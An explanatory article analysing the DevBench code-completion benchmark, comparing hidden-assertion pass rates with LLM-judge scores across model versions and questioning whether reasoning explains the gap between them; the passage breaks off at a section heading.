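# Reasoning Models and Code Quality as Measured by Tests and by LLM Judges

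## What do tests and LLM judges each measure in code?

In code completion, a language model proposes the code that should come next in a program a developer has partly written. Tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor do this inside the editor. Researchers compare models on this task mainly by running the proposed code against tests or by asking another large language model (LLM), known as an LLM judge, to rate it.

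Tests and LLM judges do not always favour the same models. *DevBench* (Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues, January 2026) scored nine models both ways on 1,800 completion tasks and suggested that reasoning ability may help code pass tests without matching what the judge looks for. A later revision introduced new tasks, new models and a different judge. Whether the suggestion holds depends on what each score measures and what "reasoning" refers to, neither of which is obvious from the names.

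### Completion tasks and hidden assertions

A completion task is a piece of code with a gap in it. The code before the gap is the prefix and the code after it is the suffix. Language models write from left to right, so they once had trouble using the suffix. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) solved this by moving a span from the middle of training documents to the end. A model trained this way learns to write the missing middle after reading both sides, and they found that it keeps all of its ordinary left-to-right ability. DevBench's prompt gives the model the prefix, a "TODO" marker and the suffix, and the model writes the code that belongs at the marker.

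Each DevBench task also stores a reference answer, called the golden completion, and a set of assertions. An assertion checks a condition while the program runs and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. To score an answer, the researchers put the model's code in the gap, run the whole program and count a pass only if every assertion holds. Hidden assertions are those the model does not see while it writes. Hiding them matters because a model that can read a test can write code to fit it. In the January version, the assertions for Java, C# and C++ were in the suffix, so a model that received the suffix could read them. The assertions for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript were in a separate section.

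Passing tests is the usual measure of functional correctness, which means that the code does what it should when it runs. The older practice was to compare the text of an answer with the text of a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against that practice because many different programs can do the same job. They added that developers themselves use tests to decide whether to accept new code. One task in the revised DevBench, for example, is to write a Java function that turns a title into a web-friendly string. The reference solution goes through the input one character at a time, while DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a chain of six text replacements. The two answers score only 0.124 for similarity, yet they give the same output on every test.

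### From samples to a pass rate

A model asked the same thing twice may write two different programs, so one attempt per task gives a noisy score. The standard remedy is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n programs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass. The score is then the average over all problems of

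1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no passing one. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one.

When k is 1, each group is a single program. Of the n groups, n − c fail, so the formula becomes 1 − (n − c)/n, which is c/n. Pass@1 is therefore the share of samples that pass, averaged over the problems.

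In one JavaScript task from the revised DevBench, for example, the prefix contains two helper functions. One compares simple values and treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than a billionth, and the other compares arrays without regard to order. The model has to write `deepEqual`, which decides whether any two values are equal, including nested objects. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote nearly the same function. Both handle null values first, pass pairs of arrays to the array helper, and compare objects key by key.

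The two functions differ in how they check for arrays. GPT-5.5 wrote `Array.isArray(a) || Array.isArray(b)`, where `||` means "or", so if either value is an array, its function returns false unless both are. DeepSeek wrote `&&`, which means "and", so its function compares an array and a plain object as if both were plain objects. One hidden assertion requires `deepEqual([], {})`, which compares an empty array with an empty object, to be false. DeepSeek's function returns true because neither value has any keys.

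All five of GPT-5.5's samples passed, and one of DeepSeek's five did. With n = 5 and c = 1, DeepSeek's pass@1 on this task is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Its pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, because six of the ten possible pairs of samples contain no passing program. Estimating pass@2 from pass@1 as 1 − (1 − 0.2)² gives 0.36, and Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

Pass@5 would be 1 for both models, which would hide the difference between them. Golnari and colleagues describe their Pass@1 as the probability that at least one generated sample passes, which a reader could take to mean that one success in five is enough. But their formula sets k to 1, so DeepSeek gets 0.2. Setting k to 1 also makes sense for completion. A high k assumes that someone who knows the tests picks the best sample, but a developer typing in an editor has no one to do this and usually sees one suggestion. The choice of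 k can change a result greatly. Codex, the early OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

### What a judge rates

In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies that use LLM judges in software engineering. They define such a judge by its inputs, which are the item to evaluate, a set of criteria (such as correctness, readability and helpfulness) and sometimes a reference answer. The judge may score a single answer, choose the better of two, or rank a longer list. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an earlier paper on judging chatbots, includes one prompt for comparing two assistants' answers and another for rating a single answer from 1 to 10. The rating prompt includes a reference answer, which the judge must first compare with the assistant's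 answer, correcting any mistakes.

An LLM judge with a reference answer can compare code with a working solution, though it may also mark down a good answer that took another approach. Without a reference, it has to infer what the code should do. A judge that compares two answers gives a preference, which can be strong even when both answers are broken.

DevBench's judge scores each answer separately for relevance, which is how well the completion fits the surrounding code, and helpfulness, which is how far it advances the developer's task. Each is scored from 0 to 5, and the judge score is their sum, averaged over five samples per task. The January judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, and the revised one is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rates the code without running it.

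LLM judges are used because tests leave a lot out. According to He and colleagues, good test suites take people a lot of work to write, and automated metrics are poor at measuring naturalness, usefulness and good practice. The abstract of *DevBench* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, cites a distinction developers make between "correct" and "useful" completions.

A reader who looks at the two `deepEqual` functions without running them could reasonably give both high marks for relevance and helpfulness. Both reuse the helper functions from the prefix, so they fit the surrounding code, and both finish the function that the developer had begun. The suffix contains seven visible checks, on rounding, array order, nested objects and nulls, and tracing DeepSeek's code by hand shows that it passes all seven. To find the flaw, the reader would have to think of comparing an array with an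 empty object.

DeepSeek's function has a second flaw. It checks that two objects have the same number of keys but not that the keys have the same names, so it treats `{a: undefined}` and `{b: 1}` as equal. The assertion about empty arrays would not catch this. A pass rate measures only whether code passed the particular checks someone wrote, so, as Golnari and colleagues warn, a passing completion may still contain hidden bugs.

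Tests can also pass code that a developer would not want. In one Python task from the January version, the prefix defines a function that fetches data from a web address, and the suffix contains a `main()` function that calls it. The golden completion between them is a single comment line. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead wrote out the whole of `main()`, duplicating the function a few lines below. The program still ran and passed. Failure was unlikely because most of the assertions check the wording of the documentation in the prefix, which the model did not write. A judge that assesses relevance could notice the duplicate.

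### Thinking and reasoning training

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. In that text, it tries out approaches, backtracks and checks its own steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known early examples. The label covers both thinking, which is the intermediate text a model produces when someone uses it, and reasoning training, which is usually reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reasoning training changes the model itself, so it may change the model's answers even when the model does no thinking.

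A model can think without being trained to. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) told ordinary models to write out their thought process between two tags before answering. A model that has been trained to think can also answer with little or no thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, are among those that let the user turn thinking on or off without changing the underlying model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used that switch to study how models weigh sources. Four models overlooked implausible numbers in a source whether they were thinking or not, so thinking cannot have been the cause. The comparison can't show whether training was the cause, because both modes use the same trained model.

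The switch also does not fully separate thinking from answering. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition with thinking on and 24% with it off. With thinking off, its answers still averaged 4,062 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 11,394 with it on, so much of the reasoning seems to have moved into the answer.

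Separating the effects of thinking and training takes at least three conditions, and *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) compares three. The first is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model run normally. The second is the same model given a prefilled thinking section that states the thinking is finished, so the model goes straight to its solution. The third is Qwen-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with the same architecture but no reasoning training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems scored by tests, the reasoning model had a lower pass@1 when it skipped its thinking, but the gap in pass@k closed as k rose to 16. With or without thinking, the reasoning model clearly beat Qwen-32B-Instruct.

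Training appears to have improved results on coding tests even when the model skipped the thinking section, and thinking appears to have helped further on the first try. It would be rash to say exactly how much each contributed, however. Skipping the section barely shortened the model's output on LiveCodeBench, which again suggests that it reasoned in the answer instead. The model had also learned from text that DeepSeek-R1 generated, so reinforcement learning had shaped it only indirectly. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found evidence that models trained on another model's output learn fundamentally different things from models trained directly by reinforcement learning.

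A claim such as "reasoning raises the pass rate but not the judge score" can be about thinking or about training, and each needs different evidence. The right test for thinking is to run one model with thinking on and off, while a test of training has to compare models that differ in little besides their training.

### Comparing a pass rate with a judge score

In the revised DevBench, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has a judge score of 9.13 out of 10 and a Pass@1 of 35.8%. The two numbers are on different scales, so the judge score cannot be read as 91% and compared with the pass rate. Pass@1 is a share of samples, and a program that fails one assertion counts the same as one that does not run. The judge score is an average of marks, and a judge can give a near miss four points out of five. Harder assertions would lower the pass rate and a stricter prompt would lower the judge score, even if the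 code stayed the same.

Subtracting pass rates from judge scores would also make most models look better when judged. In the January version, the model with the lowest pass rate, Ministral 3B from the French company Mistral, averaged at least 7.66 out of 10 in each of the six programming languages. Claude 4 Sonnet would be the only one of the nine to look worse, with a Pass@1 of 84.8% and judge scores that average about 8.1. Harder assertions could have lowered its pass rate enough to make it look better when judged too, so the sign of the difference alone isn't evidence about reasoning. "Better when judged than when tested" can only mean that a model ranks higher among the models by judge score than by pass rate.

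Rank correlation measures how far two such rankings agree. The usual form is Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no overall tendency either way) to 1 (the same order). If there are no ties, one takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, squares it, adds up the squares and computes

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of models. Suppose tests and a judge each rank nine models, as many as DevBench scored in January, and the judge merely swaps the top two. The squares add up to 2 and rho is 0.98. If instead the judge puts the best-tested model last and leaves the other eight in order, each of those moves up one place, the squares add up to 72, and rho falls to 0.4.

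One model out of place can thus make two rankings look only loosely related, and rho does not identify which one. Ranks also ignore distance, so a lead of a hundredth of a point counts the same as a lead of two points. Finding out whether reasoning models gain or lose under a judge requires comparing each one's position in both lists and checking whether the gaps between neighbours are large enough to trust.

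## What did DevBench find when it scored the same models both ways?

Each version of DevBench scores its models with both tests and a judge. No model appears in both versions, so they are best read as separate experiments on whether the models that pass the most tests also get the judge's best marks.

DevBench first appeared in *Beyond Accuracy*, a workshop paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that covered eleven models. Golnari and colleagues posted the January version, which covered nine models, on 17 January 2026 and revised it later that year. They presented the revised results at ICML 2026 under a new subtitle that describes DevBench as "interaction-grounded".

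### How the authors built the tasks

Most of the authors work at Microsoft, and they started from the company's telemetry. According to the revised paper, this covers more than a billion anonymised interactions in which developers accepted, rejected or edited a completion tool's suggestion. The researchers sampled 50,000 of these, weighted towards suggestions that developers had rejected or heavily rewritten. Three of the researchers labelled 3,000 of the sampled interactions by scenario and type of failure, and grouped the labels into clusters. A cluster became a category only if it made up at least 5% of the poorly accepted completions in at least four of the six languages and the researchers could turn it into a self-contained task.

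Six categories met these conditions. API usage tasks require a correct call to a software library. In a Python example from January, the missing line fetches a web page with the Tornado library. Code purpose tasks depend on rules that the surrounding code implies. One JavaScript prefix in the revision defines a subscription that can be pending, active, paused or cancelled, and a helper method that rejects forbidden state changes. The model has to write `activate`. The hidden assertions check that activating a subscription twice raises an error, so an answer that sets the state directly, without the helper, fails.

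Pattern matching tasks ask the model to extend a pattern in the prefix, sometimes with a trap. In one, two functions split arrays and strings into consecutive chunks by moving forward `size` items at a time. The model has to write a third function that produces overlapping windows, which means moving forward by `step` instead. A model that copies the earlier loop gets this wrong. The remaining categories are translation between code and natural language (such as writing a documentation comment), "low context" tasks of 10 to 20 lines in total, and syntax completion, which tests whether the model closes nested structures properly.

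To protect users' privacy, Golnari and colleagues did not release or reuse any real code and had language models write the tasks instead. For the revision, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks from the same 36 prompts, one for each pairing of language and category. Of the 2,052 candidates, 89 failed to run, 41 were too similar to tasks in public benchmarks, and human reviewers rejected 122. That left 1,800, or 50 for each pairing. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek also made some of the evaluated models, the researchers checked whether models did better on tasks from their own provider. They found no significant advantage, and the model rankings on the three generators' tasks correlated at 0.91 or above.

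The equal numbers make languages and categories easy to compare, but they do not reflect how often developers meet each kind of task. An overall DevBench score is therefore an average over a balanced set of difficult cases, and a model's everyday performance in an editor could be quite different.

Every model writes five completions for each task, or 9,000 per model. In January, DevBench set the temperature to 0.2, which keeps the five samples fairly similar, and capped each answer at 800 tokens. The prompt asked for code without explanations or comments.

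### January: the best-tested model came seventh

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest Pass@1 in January, at 84.8%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (80.6%) and GPT-4.1 mini (79.7%). GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came next, then DeepSeek-V3 (75.3%), DeepSeek-V3.1 (72.0%), GPT-4.1 nano (66.4%) and Ministral 3B (48.6%).

The judge, o3-mini, ranked the models differently. The table shows the judge's scores, averaged over the six languages. The last column gives the squared difference between each model's two ranks, which the rank correlation formula uses.

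| Model | Rank by Pass@1 | Rank by judge | Judge score (0–10) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 7 | 8.12 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 8.98 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 6 | 8.56 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 8.70 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 9.05 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 9.04 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 4 | 8.80 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8 | 8 | 8.02 | 0 |
| Ministral 3B | 9 | 9 | 7.95 | 0 |

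Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place on the tests to seventh with the LLM judge, while GPT-4o rose from fifth to first. The two weakest models came last on both measures. But the judge's scores varied much less between models than the test results did. Ministral 3B failed more than half the time and Claude 4 Sonnet less than a sixth of the time, yet their judge scores were only 0.17 points apart.

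Golnari and colleagues called the pattern across reasoning and non-reasoning models "mixed". They counted DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models with reasoning capabilities, and the judge rated both highly. But the judge's top model, GPT-4o, was a non-reasoning one, and Claude 4 Sonnet ranked low despite having reasoning capabilities and leading on tests. They suggested that reasoning "may enhance functional correctness" but not necessarily the judge's scores for relevance and helpfulness.

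That sentence is rightly cautious. GPT-4o led DeepSeek-V3 by only 0.01 points, so its first place is almost no evidence that judges prefer non-reasoning models. By the paper's own labels, reasoning models came second and third. The remaining evidence is Claude 4 Sonnet's score, which was 0.93 points below GPT-4o's. That gap is large given that all nine models scored within 1.1 points of each other, but it involves only one reasoning model.

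DevBench also reports wider confidence intervals for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the other models, and interprets this as a sign that the model's quality varied more, particularly on complex prompts and edge cases. If so, its low average may come from a minority of completions that the judge marked down heavily. It would be useful to know what those completions had in common.

### The revision: harder tasks and a different judge

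Pass rates roughly halved in the revision, even though the models were newer. The best, GPT-5.5, had a Pass@1 of 43.5%. The prompts for writing the tasks help explain the drop. An example prompt for C++ requires tasks where the completion must satisfy at least two constraints from the surrounding code and can't be copied from a nearby line. At least one assertion must test an edge case that the comments don't spell out. The revision also hid the assertions in all six languages, including the three in which January's models could read them.

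DevBench used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the new judge, partly because Google had made none of the nine models, which removes the risk that a judge favours its own provider's models. In January, by contrast, an OpenAI model had judged four other OpenAI models. DevBench also hid from Gemini which model had written each completion, and compared Gemini's scores with human ratings.

The table below averages both measures over the six languages.

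| Model | Pass@1 | Judge score (0–10) | Rank by Pass@1 | Rank by judge | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.6% | 6.07 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% | 5.97 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 28.2% | 6.06 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
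| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.2% | 6.07 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.0% | 5.64 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick have by far the highest judge scores, although each failed about two thirds of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes next, and the other six models are within half a point of one another. GPT-5.5, one of those six, has a Pass@1 16 points higher than GPT-5.4 Nano's but a judge score only 0.04 higher.

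These averages hide large differences between languages. The judge gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.70 in C++ and 9.75 in C#, but 5.42 in JavaScript, although its pass rates in the three languages were almost the same (45.0%, 43.7% and 45.5%). So its overall judge score of 7.71 poorly reflects its performance in any single language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher pass rate in Python than in C# (44.5% versus 18.6%) but a lower judge score (4.93 versus 7.54).

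Mistral Medium 3.5 had the strangest result, with a judge score of 9.26 even though none of its 1,500 C# completions passed. Its pass rate in C++ was 40.1%, so a single systematic fault, such as a formatting error that stops every program from compiling, seems more likely than 1,500 unrelated mistakes. The judge does not appear to have detected the problem.

The C# results also determine which model ranks first on tests. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 9.9% of the time in C#. Without C#, its average would be 46.7%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 45.4%, and Mistral would move up from sixth to fourth.

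### How the authors now explain the gap

The sentence about reasoning does not appear in the revision. The authors still label the models, and they name Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.6-27B as the non-reasoning ones, but they no longer suggest that reasoning accounts for the difference between tests and judge. (Those two models came second and last with the judge.)

Golnari and colleagues point out that the judge cannot run code, so code that looks plausible but has a bug can earn high marks. They say this is why they report Pass@1 alongside the judge score.

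One of DevBench's C++ examples shows how easily this could happen. The prefix begins a function that turns the types in a list into a short text such as "(i,d,s)". The suffix contains a `main()` function that calls a second function, `tuple_sig`, which does not exist yet. GPT-5.5 finished the first function and wrote the second. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one compact expression that does the first function's job correctly, but it never closed the function or defined `tuple_sig`, so the program does not compile. The seven other models made the same mistake. Someone who read only DeepSeek's line would probably admire it, and would have to check the suffix carefully to see what was missing.

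DevBench uses this example to explain the gap on syntax completion, where GPT-5.5 passed 51.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32.4%. The example also fits DeepSeek's very high judge score in C++.

But the judge's inability to see bugs explains Mistral's 9.22 much better than GPT-5.5's 6.11, since a judge with that limitation should be generous to every model. GPT-5.5 passed the hidden assertions more often than any other model, so undetected bugs cannot be why it scored three points lower than Mistral. The judge must have marked GPT-5.5's completions down, or Mistral's up, for some other reason, which the averages do not show.

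In the ICML abstract, Golnari and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models with the highest perceived helpfulness often fail hidden assertions, and they describe this as a tension that matters for developers' trust. The statement about failures is true, but in the revision it applies to every model, since even GPT-5.5 failed more than half the time. There would be a real tension if models that scored higher with the judge tended to do worse on the tests.

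### The rank correlations

The squared differences make it possible to check. In January they add up to 88, and with nine models the rank correlation is

rho = 1 − 6 × 88 / (9 × 80) = 0.27

In the revision they add up to 66, which gives

rho = 1 − 6 × 66 / (9 × 80) = 0.45

Both are positive, so models that did better on tests also tended to do somewhat better with the judge, though the agreement is loose.

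With only nine models, the correlation is too weak to rule out chance. If the tests and the judge ranked the models independently, rho would be at least as far from zero as 0.27 about half the time, and at least as far as 0.45 more than a fifth of the time. It would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Both results are also compatible with fairly close agreement, since the approximate 95% interval is −0.5 to 0.8 for January and −0.3 to 0.9 for the revision.

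Scoring more completions would do little to help, because each model already has 9,000, which is enough to measure its averages quite precisely. A claim about models in general would still rest on nine models, several from the same company.

The rise from 0.27 to 0.45 does not show that tests and judges now agree more, either. Claude 4 Sonnet alone contributes 36 of the 88 in January's sum of squared rank differences. January's correlation for the other eight models is 0.45, the same as in the revision.

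The revised figure is fragile for a different reason. The judge ranked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini fourth to seventh, with only 0.05 points between the highest and lowest of the four. In a single language, the 95% confidence interval for each of these scores is about ±0.25 points, so their order means very little. Reordering these four models could put rho anywhere from 0.13 to 0.55. Dropping C# hardly changes rho, giving 0.47.

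DevBench's third measure, cosine similarity, compares the wording of a completion with that of the golden completion. In the revision, the three models with the highest average similarity are DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3.5, which are also the judge's top three. Across all nine models, similarity and judge score have a rank correlation of about 0.79, compared with 0.51 in January. The judge may favour completions with roughly the length and shape of the expected answer, whether or not they work. However, similarity correlates almost as strongly with Pass@1 in the revision, at 0.76, so this evidence falls well short of explaining the judge's scores, and the idea needs to be checked on individual completions.

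## Can DevBench's gap be attributed to reasoning?

In January, Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the tests and seventh with the LLM judge, and Golnari and colleagues suggested that its reasoning capabilities might explain the gap. If they are right, the model must have been reasoning in some relevant sense, and other reasoning models should show a similar gap.

### Claude's thinking was off in January

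DevBench ran every January model at a temperature of 0.2 with at most 800 tokens of output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet can think before they answer, but only if the developer turns this on in the request. According to *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide covering both models, thinking does not work with a changed temperature, and it requires a budget of at least 1,024 tokens that is smaller than the limit on total output. DevBench's temperature and output limit are therefore both incompatible with thinking.

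Claude is also available through cloud companies, but AWS's *Extended thinking* describes the same temperature restriction and minimum budget for Amazon's service. In the notes that accompany the January code, Golnari and colleagues list three options for generating completions, none of which turns thinking on: the output folder, the temperature and the number of completions.

Claude 4 Sonnet's pass rate and judge score therefore both come from direct answers, so they can't show that thinking helps with tests or hurts with a judge. At most, they are evidence about the effects of reasoning training.

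DevBench's judge scores are weak evidence that reasoning caused the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the same company as Claude 4 Sonnet and has the same thinking feature, yet it scored 0.86 points higher, almost as large a difference as the 0.93 points between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the highest-scoring model. Whatever lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's score did not lower its predecessor's, so the cause must be more specific than having reasoning capabilities.

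DeepSeek-V3 is the third model that the January paper credits with reasoning capabilities, but that label is doubtful. DeepSeek's reasoning model at the time was R1. Golnari and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general-purpose model that answers directly. DeepSeek did use R1's output in training V3, which may explain the label. The label fits DeepSeek-V3.1 better because that model can run with thinking on or off, but it did slightly worse than V3 on both the tests and the judge's ratings.

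Under the January paper's labels, the three reasoning models average higher than the other six on both tests (80.2% to 70.4%) and judge score (8.71 to 8.51). If DeepSeek-V3 is counted as a non-reasoning model, the two remaining reasoning models, both Claude, still lead on tests (82.7% to 71.1%) and are about level with the rest on judge score (8.55 to 8.59). The January data therefore show one reasoning model with a low score but no general penalty for reasoning models.

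### A few very low scores may explain Claude 4 Sonnet's rank

The confidence intervals give a clue about where that low score came from. In Python, the judge gave Claude 4 Sonnet an average of 8.29, with a 95% interval from 7.93 to 8.64. The interval extends about 0.355 points either side of the average, and there are 300 Python tasks. The usual formula for the half-width of an interval is

half-width = 1.96 × s / √n

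where s is the standard deviation of the task scores and n is the number of tasks. Solving for s gives about 3.1 points. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 2.1.

A standard deviation of 3.1 is very large for a model that averages 8.29 out of 10, and it requires a minority of tasks with very low scores. For example, if 257 tasks scored 9.6 and the other 43 scored 0.5, the average and the interval would almost exactly match those DevBench reports. The real scores are surely more varied, but about one task in seven may have scored close to zero. Without those tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet could well have had the highest average score from the judge.

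This matters because a general difference in style, such as extra error handling that the judge marks down, should lower scores slightly on many tasks. Scores near zero suggest answers that were irrelevant, repeated existing code, or were missing. In DevBench's example of repeated code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to add a bar-chart method to a plotting class but instead wrote a scatter-plot method that already existed in the suffix. Claude 4 Sonnet may have made this sort of mistake more often than its predecessor, a hypothesis that anyone with the January completions could test by reading the lowest-scoring answers.

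### The revised averages depend on the labels

The revised DevBench at first seems to support the January suggestion better than the January data did. It names only Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.6-27B as non-reasoning models. The other seven models average higher than those two on tests (35.4% against 26.9%) but lower on judge score (6.7 against 7.4).

However, the two non-reasoning models performed very differently. Llama's Pass@1 is slightly above the reasoning models' average, and its judge score is the second highest of all nine models. Qwen is last on both measures. The group looks weak on tests only because of Qwen and strong with the judge only because of Llama.

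The nine models form 36 possible pairs. Of these, 15 have a judge average at least as high as Llama and Qwen's, and five have a Pass@1 at least as low. Only two pairs meet both conditions, Qwen with Llama and Qwen with Mistral Medium 3.5. A judge average this high with a Pass@1 this low is therefore fairly unusual, but it comes from pairing the weakest model with one of the two models that have the highest judge scores.

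A model's score also depends on whether it reasoned during the test, and the labels only describe whether it can. A comparison of thinking should count Mistral Medium 3.5 as non-reasoning if it answered directly and Qwen3.6-27B as reasoning if it thought first. The table shows how much regrouping these models changes the averages.

| Models counted as non-reasoning | Pass@1, reasoning | Pass@1, non-reasoning | Judge score, reasoning | Judge score, non-reasoning |
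|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen (DevBench's labels) | 35.4% | 26.9% | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama, Qwen and Mistral | 35.9% | 28.6% | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama only | 33.2% | 35.8% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Llama and Mistral | 33.3% | 34.0% | 6.2 | 9.2 |

Counting Qwen as a reasoning model eliminates the reasoning models' lead on tests. They score lower than the other models with the judge under all four labellings, and the gap reaches three points in the last row. If that last labelling is correct, the only two models that did not use reasoning are also the two that the judge scored highest, which would happen by chance one time in 36.

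DevBench's gap would deserve attention if the judge scores were sound, but it would still be hard to attribute to reasoning. The models also differ in maker, size and training data, and the judge scored one reasoning model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, above 9 in three of the six languages.

### Did the token limit cut answers short?

For the revision, Golnari and colleagues again used a temperature of 0.2 for models that supported it, and left reasoning models on their default settings. They kept the limit at 800 tokens.

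"Default settings" can mean different things. A newer version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a fixed thinking budget and instead uses adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts a fixed budget, but the minimum is still 1,024 tokens, which is too large for DevBench's limit, so any thinking it did must also have been adaptive.

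In Anthropic's example, the developer turns on adaptive thinking in the request. If DevBench's request left out that setting, the two Claude models may not have thought at all. Even with it on, they may have skipped thinking on many tasks. The main control is an effort level, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the usual default as thinking on most requests that benefit from it, which may not always include completions of a dozen lines. The seven reasoning models could therefore include some that thought on every task, some that thought occasionally, and some that never did.

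The 800-token limit could be a serious problem for a model that did think. The golden completions in the revision average 108 tokens, so the limit is ample for the code alone. But Anthropic counts thinking tokens towards the limit, and a model can easily use 700 tokens thinking. The answer would then stop partway through or never begin. Golnari and colleagues do not say whether thinking counted towards the limit for each of their models.

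A rough calculation shows how much the limit could distort the results. Suppose the judge would give GPT-5.5's finished answers about 9.2, as it gave Mistral's, and gives missing answers zero. If a third of GPT-5.5's answers were missing, its judge score would be 6.1, which is what DevBench reports. Its pass rate would rise from 43.5% to about 65% if only finished answers were counted. In that case, the limit would have made a strong model look mediocre on both measures, and its low judge score would be due to missing answers rather than poor code.

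Two results count against this explanation. The five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all have judge scores between 5.97 and 6.11, and models of such different sizes would be unlikely to have all lost the same share of their answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a more direct counterexample. Its judge score is more than four points lower in JavaScript than in C++, but its pass rates in the two languages are almost the same. If the limit had removed a third of its JavaScript answers, its pass rate should have been lower too.

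Qwen3.6-27B fits the explanation better because it came last on both measures, as you would expect of a model that often ran out of tokens. With thinking on, the smaller Qwen3-8B used more than 11,000 tokens per answer on competition mathematics, far more than DevBench's limit. But if Qwen3.6-27B answered directly, as its label implies, the limit can't be the reason for its poor results.

Golnari and colleagues published all five completions per task for each of the nine models, so the question is easy to settle. Counting the completions that are blank or break off mid-statement would show which models the limit affected, and recomputing both scores without them would show how much it changed their scores.

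### Three results that reasoning cannot explain

Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions all failed the tests despite a judge score of 9.26, and their average similarity to the golden completions is 0.00. Even a broken C# program would normally share some keywords and variable names with the golden completion, so a formatting error that only stopped the code from compiling should leave the similarity well above zero. Blank or missing answers would better explain the 0.00 similarity.

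Yet the judge gave these completions normal scores. Mistral's average in the other five languages is 9.21, almost the same as in C#. The judge and the tests may have been run on different text. The published code has separate scripts for running the tests, measuring similarity and calling the judge, so the judge could have scored intact completions that someone later lost or overwrote. Or the judge may have received blanks and scored them highly because the surrounding code looked good, which would cast doubt on its scores for other models too. Giving the judge a few hundred blank completions would help distinguish these explanations.

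DeepSeek V4 Pro's judge scores are above 9 in three languages and between 5.4 and 6.2 in the other three. The high scores are similar to those of Llama and Mistral, and the low ones to those of the Claude and GPT models. A judge's scores for reasoning models should not depend so heavily on the programming language, especially when the pass rates barely change.

The judge may have scored some batches of completions with a different prompt or with less of the surrounding code. DeepSeek's answers may also have been formatted differently in some languages, such as with stray text around the code that the test script removed but the judge received. If either is true, the gap between the highest scores and the rest could be partly due to how the researchers processed the files. However, the scores do not split perfectly into two groups, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's 7.54 in C# falls in between.

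The third oddity is that GPT-5.5's judge score is only 0.04 points higher than GPT-5.4 Nano's, although its pass rate is 16 percentage points higher. Both are reasoning models from OpenAI, so the reasoning label can't explain this. Suppose passing answers get the same average judge score for both models, and so do failing answers. Passing would then raise the judge's score by only about a quarter of a point (0.04 / 0.163). Allowing for sampling error, the increase could be up to about one point out of ten.

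That may mean that the judge barely distinguishes working code from broken code in these models' answers. Or GPT-5.5 may write better code but have some habit that lowers the judge's scores, so that the two effects cancel out. The averages fit both explanations equally well.

### Narrow confidence intervals do not rule out faults

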